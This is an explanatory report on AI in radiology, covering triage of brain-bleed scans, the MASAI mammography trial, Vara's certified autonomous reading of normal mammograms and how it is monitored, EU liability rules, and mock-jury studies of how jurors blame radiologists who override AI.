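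In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025), Fang, Johnston and colleagues at Stanford tried to catch errors before the radiologist reports. They trained five other models to look for bleeds and treated disagreement with the commercial program as a warning. The commercial program made 592 errors on 2,919 scans, and all five models agreed with it on 138 of those errors. The warnings were most useful for checking scans the program had flagged. They were least useful when it had found no bleed, as with the man in fourth place. For those scans, the warnings did more good than harm only if bleeds were very common, at 30% of scans. At 5%, the false alarms outweighed the gain in accuracy.

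The American College of Radiology has built several programmes to help hospitals with this. ARCH-AI, which began in 2024, recognises sites that set up a committee to oversee AI, keep an inventory of their algorithms and monitor their performance, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR launches AI quality assurance program for radiology facilities*. The committee reviews the vendor's evidence and decides what local testing an algorithm needs, according to AHRA, an association of imaging managers. Sites also contribute to a national registry, Assess-AI, which tracks changes in scanners, protocols and software versions and compares AI results with radiologists' reports, the American College of Radiology says. An online calculator estimates how often a product will be wrong, given how common the disease is among a practice's patients. A service like the VA's could have used it to anticipate false flags.

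The American College of Radiology (2026) announced that its council had approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI that year. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the council expects to approve formal accreditation in spring 2027. When Radiology Business covered the registry's expansion, only four health systems were fully connected to it, and dozens more were preparing to join. Like any comparison with radiologists' reports, the registry would not reveal a bleed that both the radiologist and the software missed.

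### Who answers for the wait

The labels support the view that triage software leaves the radiologist's duty unchanged. According to an Infervision label, which Innolitics (2021) reproduces, unflagged scans still go through the usual process. Hayes lists the same point among the FDA's recommendations on stroke software. On this view, the software can only help, because a radiologist eventually reads every scan and has to find what is on it.

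The radiologist is still responsible for the reading. If the radiologist opens the man's scan at 2:50 and overlooks the blood, the software's failure to flag it is a poor excuse. Radiologists can correct many of the software's errors once they look at the scan. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, the AI alone made 43 errors, radiologists alone made 29, and the two together made 7.

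But the labels guarantee only that somebody will read the scan, and the man is complaining about when it was read. At 2:30 the radiologist was following the worklist and reading another patient's scan. She may still share some of the blame for the delay if she could see that he took blood thinners and had a sudden headache, since she could have opened his scan early. If she could see only a list of names with two flags at the top, she could hardly have known to do so.

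The developer and the hospital made the decisions that kept him waiting. The developer set the threshold for flagging a scan. A lower one might have caught his bleed, but it would also have moved more healthy patients ahead of everyone still unflagged, and the VA's program already flagged about one scan in ten. The hospital decided to move flagged scans to the front of the queue, to send the alerts to a radiologist who was already busy, and to staff the night with one radiologist. Only the hospital could have checked how long patients with missed bleeds were waiting.

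The hospital has a reasonable defence. The woman in ninth place gained 80 minutes and the man lost 20, and if most bleeds get a flag, patients with bleeds may do better on average. The man would also have to prove that the 20 minutes made a difference, which is hard with a slow bleed. But this defence depends on the software saving time, and in Birmingham it did not. A hospital that has never measured its own waiting times can't honestly claim the benefit. It could also have limited the harm, for example with a simple rule that no emergency scan may wait more than 40 minutes, whatever the software flags. Under that rule, the radiologist would have opened the man's scan on time if it had arrived at 1:50 or earlier.

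## Breast screening with one radiologist or none: the MASAI trial and Vara's certification

Triage software for emergency scans changes the order in which scans are read, but a radiologist still opens every scan. In breast screening, software has started to determine how many radiologists look at a mammogram. MASAI, a Swedish trial, used AI to decide whether each mammogram needed one reader or two. In September 2026 Vara won European certification for software that can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist seeing them. The evidence for using one radiologist is much stronger than the evidence for using none.

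| Arrangement | Mammograms the AI considers low-risk | Other mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary double reading | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |
| PRAIM (Germany) | Two radiologists, who may see a "normal" tag | Two radiologists, who may see an alert |
| MASAI (Sweden) | One radiologist | Two radiologists |
| Vara's autonomous triage | No radiologist | At least one radiologist |

### What MASAI found

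Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, so nearly nine in ten mammograms must have had only one reader.

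If the AI and one radiologist miss cancers that a second radiologist would have caught, some of those cancers should appear before the next screening. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers over two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

| Measure | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
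|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to test whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one, not whether it is better. The researchers decided in advance to tolerate an increase in interval cancers of up to 20%. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval was below 1.20, so the AI met the criterion for non-inferiority.

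The result makes it unlikely that AI-supported screening raises interval cancers by more than a fifth. It does not show that AI reduces them, although The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* says it does. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, and an 18% increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 3,200 women. The trial also passed only narrowly. By a rough calculation, two or three more interval cancers in the AI group, which had 82, would have pushed the upper end of that range past the 20% limit. Still, the best single estimate favours the AI, and few screening programmes have such good evidence for any change they make.

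The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of tumours, so most of the other 65 were probably cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening or later. Some might never have harmed anyone. Finding a small invasive cancer two years early may save a woman's life, but finding a harmless one exposes her to unnecessary treatment. The trial's results don't yet show how many of each were found, and lead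 researcher Kristina Lång wants to follow the same women through further screening rounds.

MASAI removed a reader from most mammograms and also gave the remaining one the software's marks, so it doesn't show what either change would do alone. However, its results include any harm from automation bias. If the absence of marks led some radiologists to overlook cancers, as it did in the eye-tracking experiment, those cancers are among the 82.

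Lång says many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI-supported screening. A radiologist still sees every mammogram in these programmes, and the trial's first author, Jessie Gommers, told The ASCO Post that the results do not support replacing professionals with AI. But a radiologist who reads a low-risk mammogram no longer has a second reader to catch her mistakes. The programme chose to remove the second reader, so it should have to defend that decision if a woman complains about a missed cancer. The MASAI results are a respectable defence if the programme uses the AI much as the trial did.

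### What radiologists add by reading the normal ones

PRAIM offers the best indication of how many cancers a programme would miss by going from one reader to none, because radiologists also read the mammograms that Vara's software classified as normal. Eisemann and colleagues report that the AI group had 154,891 of these mammograms. Radiologists sent 8,032 of them to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 82 had a biopsy and 20 had cancer. That is about one cancer for every 7,700 mammograms classified as normal.

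Finding each of those cancers took about 15,500 readings, 400 consensus conferences and 95 recalls. At the study's average of 39 seconds for a mammogram tagged normal, the readings alone would take about 170 hours. The strongest argument for leaving such mammograms unread is that a radiologist could probably find more disease by spending that time on something else.

Eisemann and colleagues simulated that policy by recalculating the results as if the AI had closed all these examinations itself. The percentages compare the AI group with the control group.

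| Measure | Radiologists read every mammogram | AI closes the normal ones |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | +17.6% | +16.7% |
| Women recalled | −2.5% | −15.0% |
| Consensus conferences | +1.4% | −19.4% |
| Biopsies | +8.2% | +5.8% |

The number of readings would fall by 57%, and the programme would still find a sixth more cancers. The extra cancers came from the mammograms that radiologists still read, with the help of the AI's alerts, and a programme can use those alerts without leaving any mammogram unread. The fair comparison is therefore between the two columns, which shows that closing the normal examinations would miss a few more cancers but lead to far fewer recalls and much less work.

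The number of cancers missed may also be higher than 20, because the "normal" tag may have made some radiologists in the AI group less suspicious. The control group's rate was one cancer for every 4,300 such mammograms. If a programme screened a million women a year and the AI closed 57% of the examinations, it would miss 73 cancers that radiologists would have caught, based on the AI group's rate, or about 130, based on the control group's. It would also spare six or seven thousand women a recall, nearly all of them healthy.

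Neither figure includes cancers that the software and both radiologists missed. Neither policy would have found those at screening, but they affect how far to trust a "normal" result. The simulation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they did in the study. With most of the normal mammograms removed, cancer would be about twice as common among those they read, and the Swedish experiment with many cancers suggests that this could make them quicker to suspect it.

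### What Vara's certificate allows

VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), an investor's copy of the company's announcement, describes what the certificate covers. CE certification allows a company to sell a device in the European Economic Area. Vara's software is now in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. It may report examinations it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist, but at least one radiologist must read every other examination. The certificate covers organised screening only, so a woman who sees her doctor about a lump will still have a radiologist read her mammogram.

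The words "at least one" matter because Vara already had approval for its software to act as an independent second reader. In principle, a programme could combine the two uses, so that no radiologist read the clearly normal mammograms and only one read each of the rest.

Vara presents PRAIM as an important part of the evidence for the certificate, but PRAIM did not test the certified arrangement. Radiologists in that study read every mammogram, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out. Vara also paid for the study, according to MedTech Dive. An earlier study came closer to testing what was certified. Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* describes how researchers from Vara and two hospitals ran the software on nearly 1.2 million old German mammograms, letting it report the likely normal ones and refer the rest to radiologists. This was more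 accurate and reduced the workload, but the study was retrospective and did not affect any woman's result.

A notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices for the European market, reviewed Vara's application. The Next Web notes that Vara has not said which one. It also notes that none of these gaps makes the certificate unsound, which seems right. The software may well be safe enough to work alone, but screening programmes don't yet have a prospective study of it doing so.

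Certification also does not require anyone to use the software. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, wrote that programmes will not adopt it "tomorrow", and any use depends on national guidelines. Germany's binding guideline requires two radiologists to read each examination, and Britain's breast screening programme requires two human readers. Guideline writers now have an actual certified product to accept or refuse.

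### How the monitoring works

Vara attributes the certificate partly to a monitoring system called ATMON. For each screening site, ATMON does three things:

1. It sets the operating point, the score below which an examination counts as clearly normal.
2. It tracks changes in the mammography machines, the health of the system, daily performance signals, and the rates of recall and cancer detection.
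3. It returns the site to full radiologist reading if these signals move outside set limits.

A British study of Google's software shows why such a system is necessary. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program found more cancers than the first human reader in a test on 115,973 old mammograms. The researchers then ran it at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care, using a threshold based on data from 2016. At one of the two screening services, it would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first reader, and at the other, 12.3% compared with 5.3%.

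After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the program's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The program still ranked cancers above healthy breasts as well as before, but its scores were no longer comparable with those from 2016. There had been a sign of this in the old mammograms, where the program recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those screened on an older model.

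That mistake was easy to notice because it produced too many recalls. If the scores had shifted the other way, the program would have cleared too many women, and a busy clinic might have welcomed the lighter workload. ATMON should catch a large shift in either direction, because the share of examinations the AI closes would rise or fall within days.

A problem that affects only cancers would be much harder to detect. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year and normally finds 128 cancers, which is PRAIM's rate. A software update on its mammography machines makes faint calcifications harder to see, and the AI wrongly closes ten more examinations that show cancer. The share of examinations closed barely changes, because the AI closes more than 11,000 a year. The number of cancers found falls to 118, but a yearly count of 128 often varies that much by chance. Kelly and colleagues saw such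 large swings from week to week that they expected drift to be hard to detect in screening. Neither Vara's announcement nor Muff's post gives the limits that would trigger ATMON, so nobody outside the company can work out how many missed cancers would trigger it.

Radiologists could check a random sample of the examinations that the AI had closed. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, suggest this for chest X-rays, because ordinary audits compare readers with one another and these examinations would have no reader. A sample would reveal a gross failure, such as a batch of blurred images that the AI had passed, but would rarely reveal missed cancers. If radiologists at the same site reread 5% of the closed examinations, they would check about 570 a year and, at PRAIM's rate, find one cancer every 14 years. A national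 programme could pool its samples and link every closed examination to its cancer registry. Even then, it would learn of a subtle fault mostly from women who already had interval cancers.

Muff compares the arrangement to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilots for difficult stretches, but airline pilots stay in the cockpit throughout. If the AI closes 57% of examinations and two radiologists read each of the others, a site needs fewer than half as many readings as before. When ATMON returns the site to full reading, the number of readings immediately more than doubles. A site that had cut its staff would have to find radiologists quickly or let women wait. A programme should decide before it starts where those radiologists will come from.

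### ChestLink, four years after certification

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a Class IIb certificate in 2022 for reporting chest X-rays with no abnormality. MedImaging International (2022) reported that ChestLink could automate 15% to 40% of chest X-ray reporting. Its history suggests that use can lag far behind certification.

One early customer for Oxipit's ChestLink was a large public clinic in Kaunas. According to Oxipit's *Kaunas city polyclinic picks ChestLink to speed up preventative health checks* (2022), the clinic introduced the software in its occupational medicine centre, which examines workers and drivers. People with clearly normal X-rays could be cleared and go home at once. An occupational medicine centre is probably the easiest place to begin, because most of the people it examines are well. Oxipit said that ChestLink could report 26% of the clinic's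 chest X-rays, a measure of the software's capability and not of how many reports it had issued.

It is hard to tell how many hospitals let ChestLink report alone today. The Swedish imaging company Sectra, which bought Oxipit in spring 2026, says Oxipit's products are used in multiple markets but gives no number for autonomous reporting (Sectra, 2026). According to the law firm Sorainen, the diagnostics group Unilabs agreed to integrate ChestLink, with an option to extend it across its network. But when the German Medical Institute in Cyprus chose Oxipit's software in March 2026, Oxipit (2026) listed detection, triage and draft reports among its uses, not autonomous reporting. This evidence suggests that autonomous use is limited, though a few busy sites could be issuing many reports without attracting attention.

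Part of the delay is deliberate, because Oxipit introduces ChestLink in stages, starting with X-rays that radiologists have already reported. Hospitals also have to decide how cautious the software should be. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of programs that sort normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. A program in Denmark caught 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% of the normal ones, so it would save radiologists little work. An Indian program sorted 99.8% of X-rays by itself but missed a third of the abnormal ones.

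Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use. Their best evidence is a Russian study, also led by Vasilev, of 575,549 X-rays in routine practice. The software sorted 55% of them and missed 290 of about 260,000 abnormal ones. No other large study was done under real-world conditions. Its reported specificity of 100% is far higher than that of most other studies, so hospitals elsewhere should be wary of expecting the same.

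A normal chest X-ray is also less conclusive than it sounds. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray shows nothing. A radiologist who read the request would know this. If software analyses only the image, the doctor who gets its report has to remember that the patient may still need a CT scan.

### When nobody read the image

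Suppose the AI classifies a woman's mammogram as normal and no radiologist reads it. Fourteen months later she finds a lump, and radiologists who review the old image agree that the tumour was visible. She can't accuse a radiologist of misreading it, but she could complain about the developer, whose software missed the tumour, or about the screening programme, which decided that no radiologist would check.

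British hospitals can't yet lawfully let software issue a report alone because, according to Nash and colleagues, the regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign it. They add that the instructions for most radiology AI make the professional who uses it responsible for every decision, a rule that is hard to apply when no professional is involved. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital, and there is no established framework for choosing between them.

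Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge should be able to recognise automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. This duty does not yet apply to Vara, although Muff wrote as though it did. An amending law published in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, as the law firm Cooley explains. A company that has lawfully put a model of a device on the market before that date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The amendment also allows the EU to limit some of the Act's requirements where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

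Even when Article 14 applies, monitoring like ATMON's may not satisfy it. With ATMON, people can see that a site's figures have changed and stop the software, but they can't disregard the result for a particular woman, because nobody looks at her mammogram before she gets the letter. A regulator could reasonably accept oversight of the whole system, since checking each image would defeat the purpose of autonomous reporting. The programme should then tell women plainly that people oversee the system but don't check each mammogram.

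EU rules on compensation for defective products date from 1985 and were updated in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. Under the directive, a company that sells AI under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The directive expressly treats software as a product, but it covers only products that reach the market after the December 2026 deadline. A woman's right to compensation under it will therefore depend on when the software went on sale and whether her country has passed its law.

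To hold the developer liable without fault, the woman must still show that the software was defective and that the defect harmed her, although a court may presume one or both if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Vara could answer that no screening test finds every cancer, and that everyone expected the software to miss one in several thousand examinations. That defence would be good for an isolated miss but poor if the site had changed its machines, the AI's scores had shifted, and ATMON had failed to return the site to full reading.

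A claim against the screening programme would usually fall under national negligence law instead, because the programme used the software but did not make it. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for new legislation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament's centrist groups disagree about reviving such rules. For now, the woman's claim against the developer is becoming easier, but not her claim against the programme that chose to leave her mammogram unread.

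### Objections from radiologists and patients

Most radiologists who have expressed a view seem to oppose autonomous reading, at least for chest X-rays. After a debate at the RSNA's 2025 meeting, 68.4% of respondents to an informal poll agreed with Warren Gefter that AI was not yet accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to work alone. RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* reports that the other 31.6% sided with Saurabh Jha, who thinks reading a chest X-ray no longer requires a medical degree. According to Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Jha compared the task to a blood count, which a machine produces without a pathologist confirming each number.

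The comparison with blood counts is helpful, but it also supports the sceptics. Laboratories trust their machines because staff regularly test them with samples of known composition. A hospital could likewise test its AI on a fixed set of mammograms with known outcomes, but that wouldn't show how the AI handles images from a mammography machine installed later.

Amy Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, objected that 15% to 20% of AI-written reports contain unsupported statements. This is a serious problem for software that writes whole reports, but it matters little for products like Vara's and ChestLink, which only separate clearly normal images from the rest. Hong also objected that no legal framework assigns responsibility for findings the AI misses, which applies to both kinds of software.

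Nash and colleagues worry that without the easy cases, radiologists' work would be more tiring and they might lose their sense of what normal looks like. Trainees would see fewer normal images, and learning to call an image normal with confidence is one of the harder parts of the job. Hospitals could mix some normal images back into the worklist or use them for teaching. This would use up some of the time saved, but the same images could serve as the random sample for checking the AI.

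Patients appear to be more sceptical than radiologists. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. One reply is that people may change their minds once they know how rarely a second look at a clearly normal image finds anything. Only 43 women opted out of the silent London study, which included more than 9,000 examinations, but the software did not influence participants' care.

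A screening programme could ask women whether they accept a purely automated diagnosis. Nash and colleagues think British data protection law may oblige hospitals to let patients refuse one anyway, and they want reports to state when AI wrote them. A radiologist would read the mammograms of women who declined, as before. If the survey is a good guide, most women would decline, and the programme would save radiologists very little reading.

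## Mock juries: how blame changes when the radiologist disagrees with the AI

When a radiologist rejects an AI warning that turns out to be right, an American jury may have to decide whether she was careless. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that courts have set few precedents on how AI affects a malpractice claim. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases. These mock jurors have mostly judged doctors more harshly for overriding a correct AI than for agreeing with a wrong one, even when the patient suffered the same harm.

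### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues at Brown University and elsewhere published the main radiology experiment in 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults whose main language was English, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Of the participants, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and the other 682 about one who missed a lung cancer.

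The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case, which differed only in the details about AI. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met her duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided with the patient.

| What participants learned about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
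|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient was higher than when the radiologist had no AI, by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. When the AI had missed it too, the share was slightly lower than without AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

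Bernstein suggests that people often think of AI as magic, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. That may partly explain why the participants were harsher, but they also had a sensible reason to be. The flag gave the radiologist a warning she would not have had without AI, and a competent radiologist should miss fewer bleeds after a warning. The flag also suggests that the image contained some sign of the bleed, although software can sometimes detect things that people can't.

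### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

In the bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false (an FDR of 50%) removed the penalty for disagreeing with it. Telling them that only 1% of its negative results were wrong (an FOR of 1%) helped a radiologist who agreed with it. In the cancer case, the same information reduced the share siding with the patient by only 6 or 7 points. With about 135 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so the evidence for disclosing error rates comes mainly from the bleed case.

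A false discovery rate (FDR) of 50% is a weaker excuse for dismissing a flag than it sounds, because a flagged scan still has an even chance of showing a bleed. That is a strong reason to look again, but the mock jurors heard the 50% figure without a lawyer for the patient to make this point. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), only about one flag in five was correct according to the radiologists' own reports, so a radiologist there would have had more reason to doubt a flag than the radiologist in the experiment.

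The 1% figure needs the same caution, because negative results are usually right when few patients have the disease. It is also an average, so a patient with sudden stroke symptoms may be much more likely to have a bleed than the typical patient with a negative result.

The researchers suggest that error rates may also have helped the radiologist because thinking about a machine's mistakes makes jurors more forgiving of human ones. If so, telling jurors how often radiologists miss bleeds might help a radiologist who had no AI at all. The experiment didn't test this, so it can't separate this effect from that of jurors understanding the software better.

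### One look or two

Bernstein's team used the missed bleed again in a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke, and the treating doctor wants to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make bleeding worse. The AI flags the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

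The researchers randomly assigned 282 participants to one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag. In the other, she read it without the AI, then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. AJMC calls this a "double read", though in breast screening that term means that two different people read the scan.

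Of the 142 participants who read the first version, 74.7% found against the radiologist, close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment. Of the 140 who read the second, 52.9% did. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is 11 to 33 percentage points. The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI, so reading the scan before seeing the AI's result seems to have removed most or all of the extra blame. The experiment didn't test whether this would also help when the AI misses the bleed.

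Participants probably thought the radiologist who looked once had dismissed the AI's warning without enough effort. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single look as passive deference to the AI, but this radiologist disagreed with it. Negligence law is concerned with how much care a professional took, so it is reasonable for jurors to give some credit for a second look.

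However, a procedure that makes a radiologist look more careful may not make her more accurate. In the Milan mammography experiment, radiologists who formed an opinion first still followed the AI's wrong ratings almost as often as those who saw the ratings first. Reading twice also takes longer, as Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026). A hospital could be paying for the extra time mainly to improve its position in court. It would also need to record the first opinion before showing the AI's result, or the radiologist might be unable to prove she had read the scan independently.

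### Following bad advice

Research on treatment decisions compares following wrong advice with rejecting correct advice more directly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and her physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

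Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries. Higher ratings mean less blame.

| Dose the physician gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
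|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Comparing cases with the same dose and the same harm isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, a physician who gave the standard dose was rated 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the high dose. Disagreeing with the AI therefore lowered the rating by 1.22 points, and the drop was the same for physicians who gave the high dose. Giving the high dose instead of the standard one lowered the rating by only 0.68 points, so agreement with the AI affected the rating more than standard care did.

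The participants preferred a physician who followed an AI that was wrong for the patient over one who overrode an AI that was right.

Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of their participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks. The rejection groups ended up much smaller than the acceptance groups, which could have distorted the comparison, but the results were similar when the researchers included everyone.

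Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a successful replication. The pattern did hold, but the effect of disagreeing with the AI fell from 1.22 points to 0.42. People may have become more aware that AI makes mistakes, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. Either way, the penalty physicians face in 2026 may be smaller than the 2020 results suggested. The German physicians rated most decisions more leniently than the public did, but they too gave their lowest rating to a colleague who rejected the AI's advice to use the standard dose.

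In an older experiment, reported in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, Pezzo and Pezzo (2006) asked medical students and undergraduates to judge doctors whose cases had ended badly. Participants blamed a doctor less if he had followed a computerised decision aid against his own judgement than if he had no aid. They blamed a doctor who overrode the aid about as much as one without it. In the radiology experiment, agreeing with the AI did not clearly reduce blame, and disagreeing with it increased blame. The results differ on whether using software helps or hurts a doctor overall, but in both experiments participants blamed doctors less for agreeing with the software than for disagreeing with it.

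However, choosing a dose differs from reading a scan. A reasonable dose can still harm a patient, so jurors may accept that a careful physician could have chosen it. But a scan either shows a bleed or doesn't, and jurors who know that it does may find it harder to imagine how a careful radiologist missed it.

### Why another test looks safe

These attitudes give a radiologist a reason to follow up flags that she thinks are false. If she orders another test and the patient is healthy, the patient has worried and someone has to pay for the test, but a lawsuit is unlikely. If she dismisses the flag and is wrong, she is in the situation where jurors in the experiments were least sympathetic. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird warns radiologists that mistakenly disagreeing with AI "will be used against you". Most American lawsuits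 against radiologists already concern diagnostic errors or a failure to communicate findings or recommend more tests, according to AuntMinnie's *7 malpractice risks in radiology and how to mitigate them*.

In the hypothetical screening programme described earlier, a careful radiologist dismissed 450 of the 545 flags, and five of the 450 women had cancer. Recalling all 450 would find those five cancers and prevent five possible lawsuits, but 445 women would be recalled needlessly, or 89 for each cancer found. The German PRAIM programme recalled about six women for each cancer. Few programmes would choose the extra recalls on medical grounds.

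Heeding a flag out of caution can also harm some patients. If the radiologist in the stroke case had deferred to a false flag, the patient might have missed t-PA and been disabled by the clot. That patient could sue too, but none of these experiments included such a case.

When the AI finds nothing, the incentive may work in the opposite direction. In the bleed case, 34% of participants found against a radiologist who had agreed with an AI whose negative results were wrong 1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a radiologist without AI. If real juries reacted similarly, agreeing with a negative result could give a radiologist some protection. Yet in several experiments, readers were more likely to miss a cancer that the software had missed when they used the software than when they read without it.

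### Whether radiologists order more tests

In the sham-AI chest X-ray experiment, needless CT scans rose slightly when radiologists believed the AI's results would stay on file. This is the best direct evidence that radiologists respond to this incentive, but it is weak because the rise was only about two readings out of 40.

The same experiment's results for cancers that the AI had labelled normal suggest a different motive. If radiologists were mainly ordering tests to protect themselves, a permanent record should have led them to miss fewer of these cancers. Instead, Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists missed 33% when the AI's result would stay in the file and 27% when it would not, though chance could explain this difference. The record seems to have pushed radiologists towards agreeing with the AI, whether that meant ordering more tests or fewer.

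The pressure may be greater in practice, because nobody could sue over those X-rays. According to *Radiologist burnout*, fear of a lawsuit caused stress for more than half of the respondents in a survey of the Society of Breast Imaging, and some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images.

But radiologists do not defer to every flag. VA radiologists rejected most of the flags they received. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, while about half trusted it when it agreed. A radiologist can distrust a flag and still order a test to protect herself, so these answers don't show whether flags lead to defensive testing. A hospital could learn more by comparing how often follow-up tests were ordered before and after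 it started keeping AI results in patients' files, provided it changed nothing else about the software.

### How far a mock jury resembles a real one

The participants in these experiments read a short description and answered alone. Real jurors hear witnesses and then argue with one another, which could make the effect of AI larger or smaller. If juries of 12 were drawn from the same population as the participants in the bleed case, at least seven jurors would initially side with the patient in about 56% of juries when the radiologist had no AI, and in 92% when the AI had found the bleed. If every jury followed its initial majority, the 17-point difference between individuals would grow to 36 points between juries. But a sceptical juror might also persuade the others during deliberation that the AI's flag proved little.

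Expert witnesses could matter even more. The radiologist's expert might testify that most colleagues would have missed the bleed, and the patient's expert might point it out on the scan. The participants had to guess whether a competent radiologist would have seen it, and the AI's result was one of their few clues. With better evidence about the image, they might have given the AI less weight.

An experiment from before modern AI supports this suspicion. In *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) sent jury-eligible adults a DVD of a malpractice trial about possible appendicitis. In some versions, the physician had used a scoring system to help decide whether to operate. Using it did not affect whether jurors thought he had met the standard of care. But among jurors who found against him, those who saw him go against the score wanted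 a harsher punishment.

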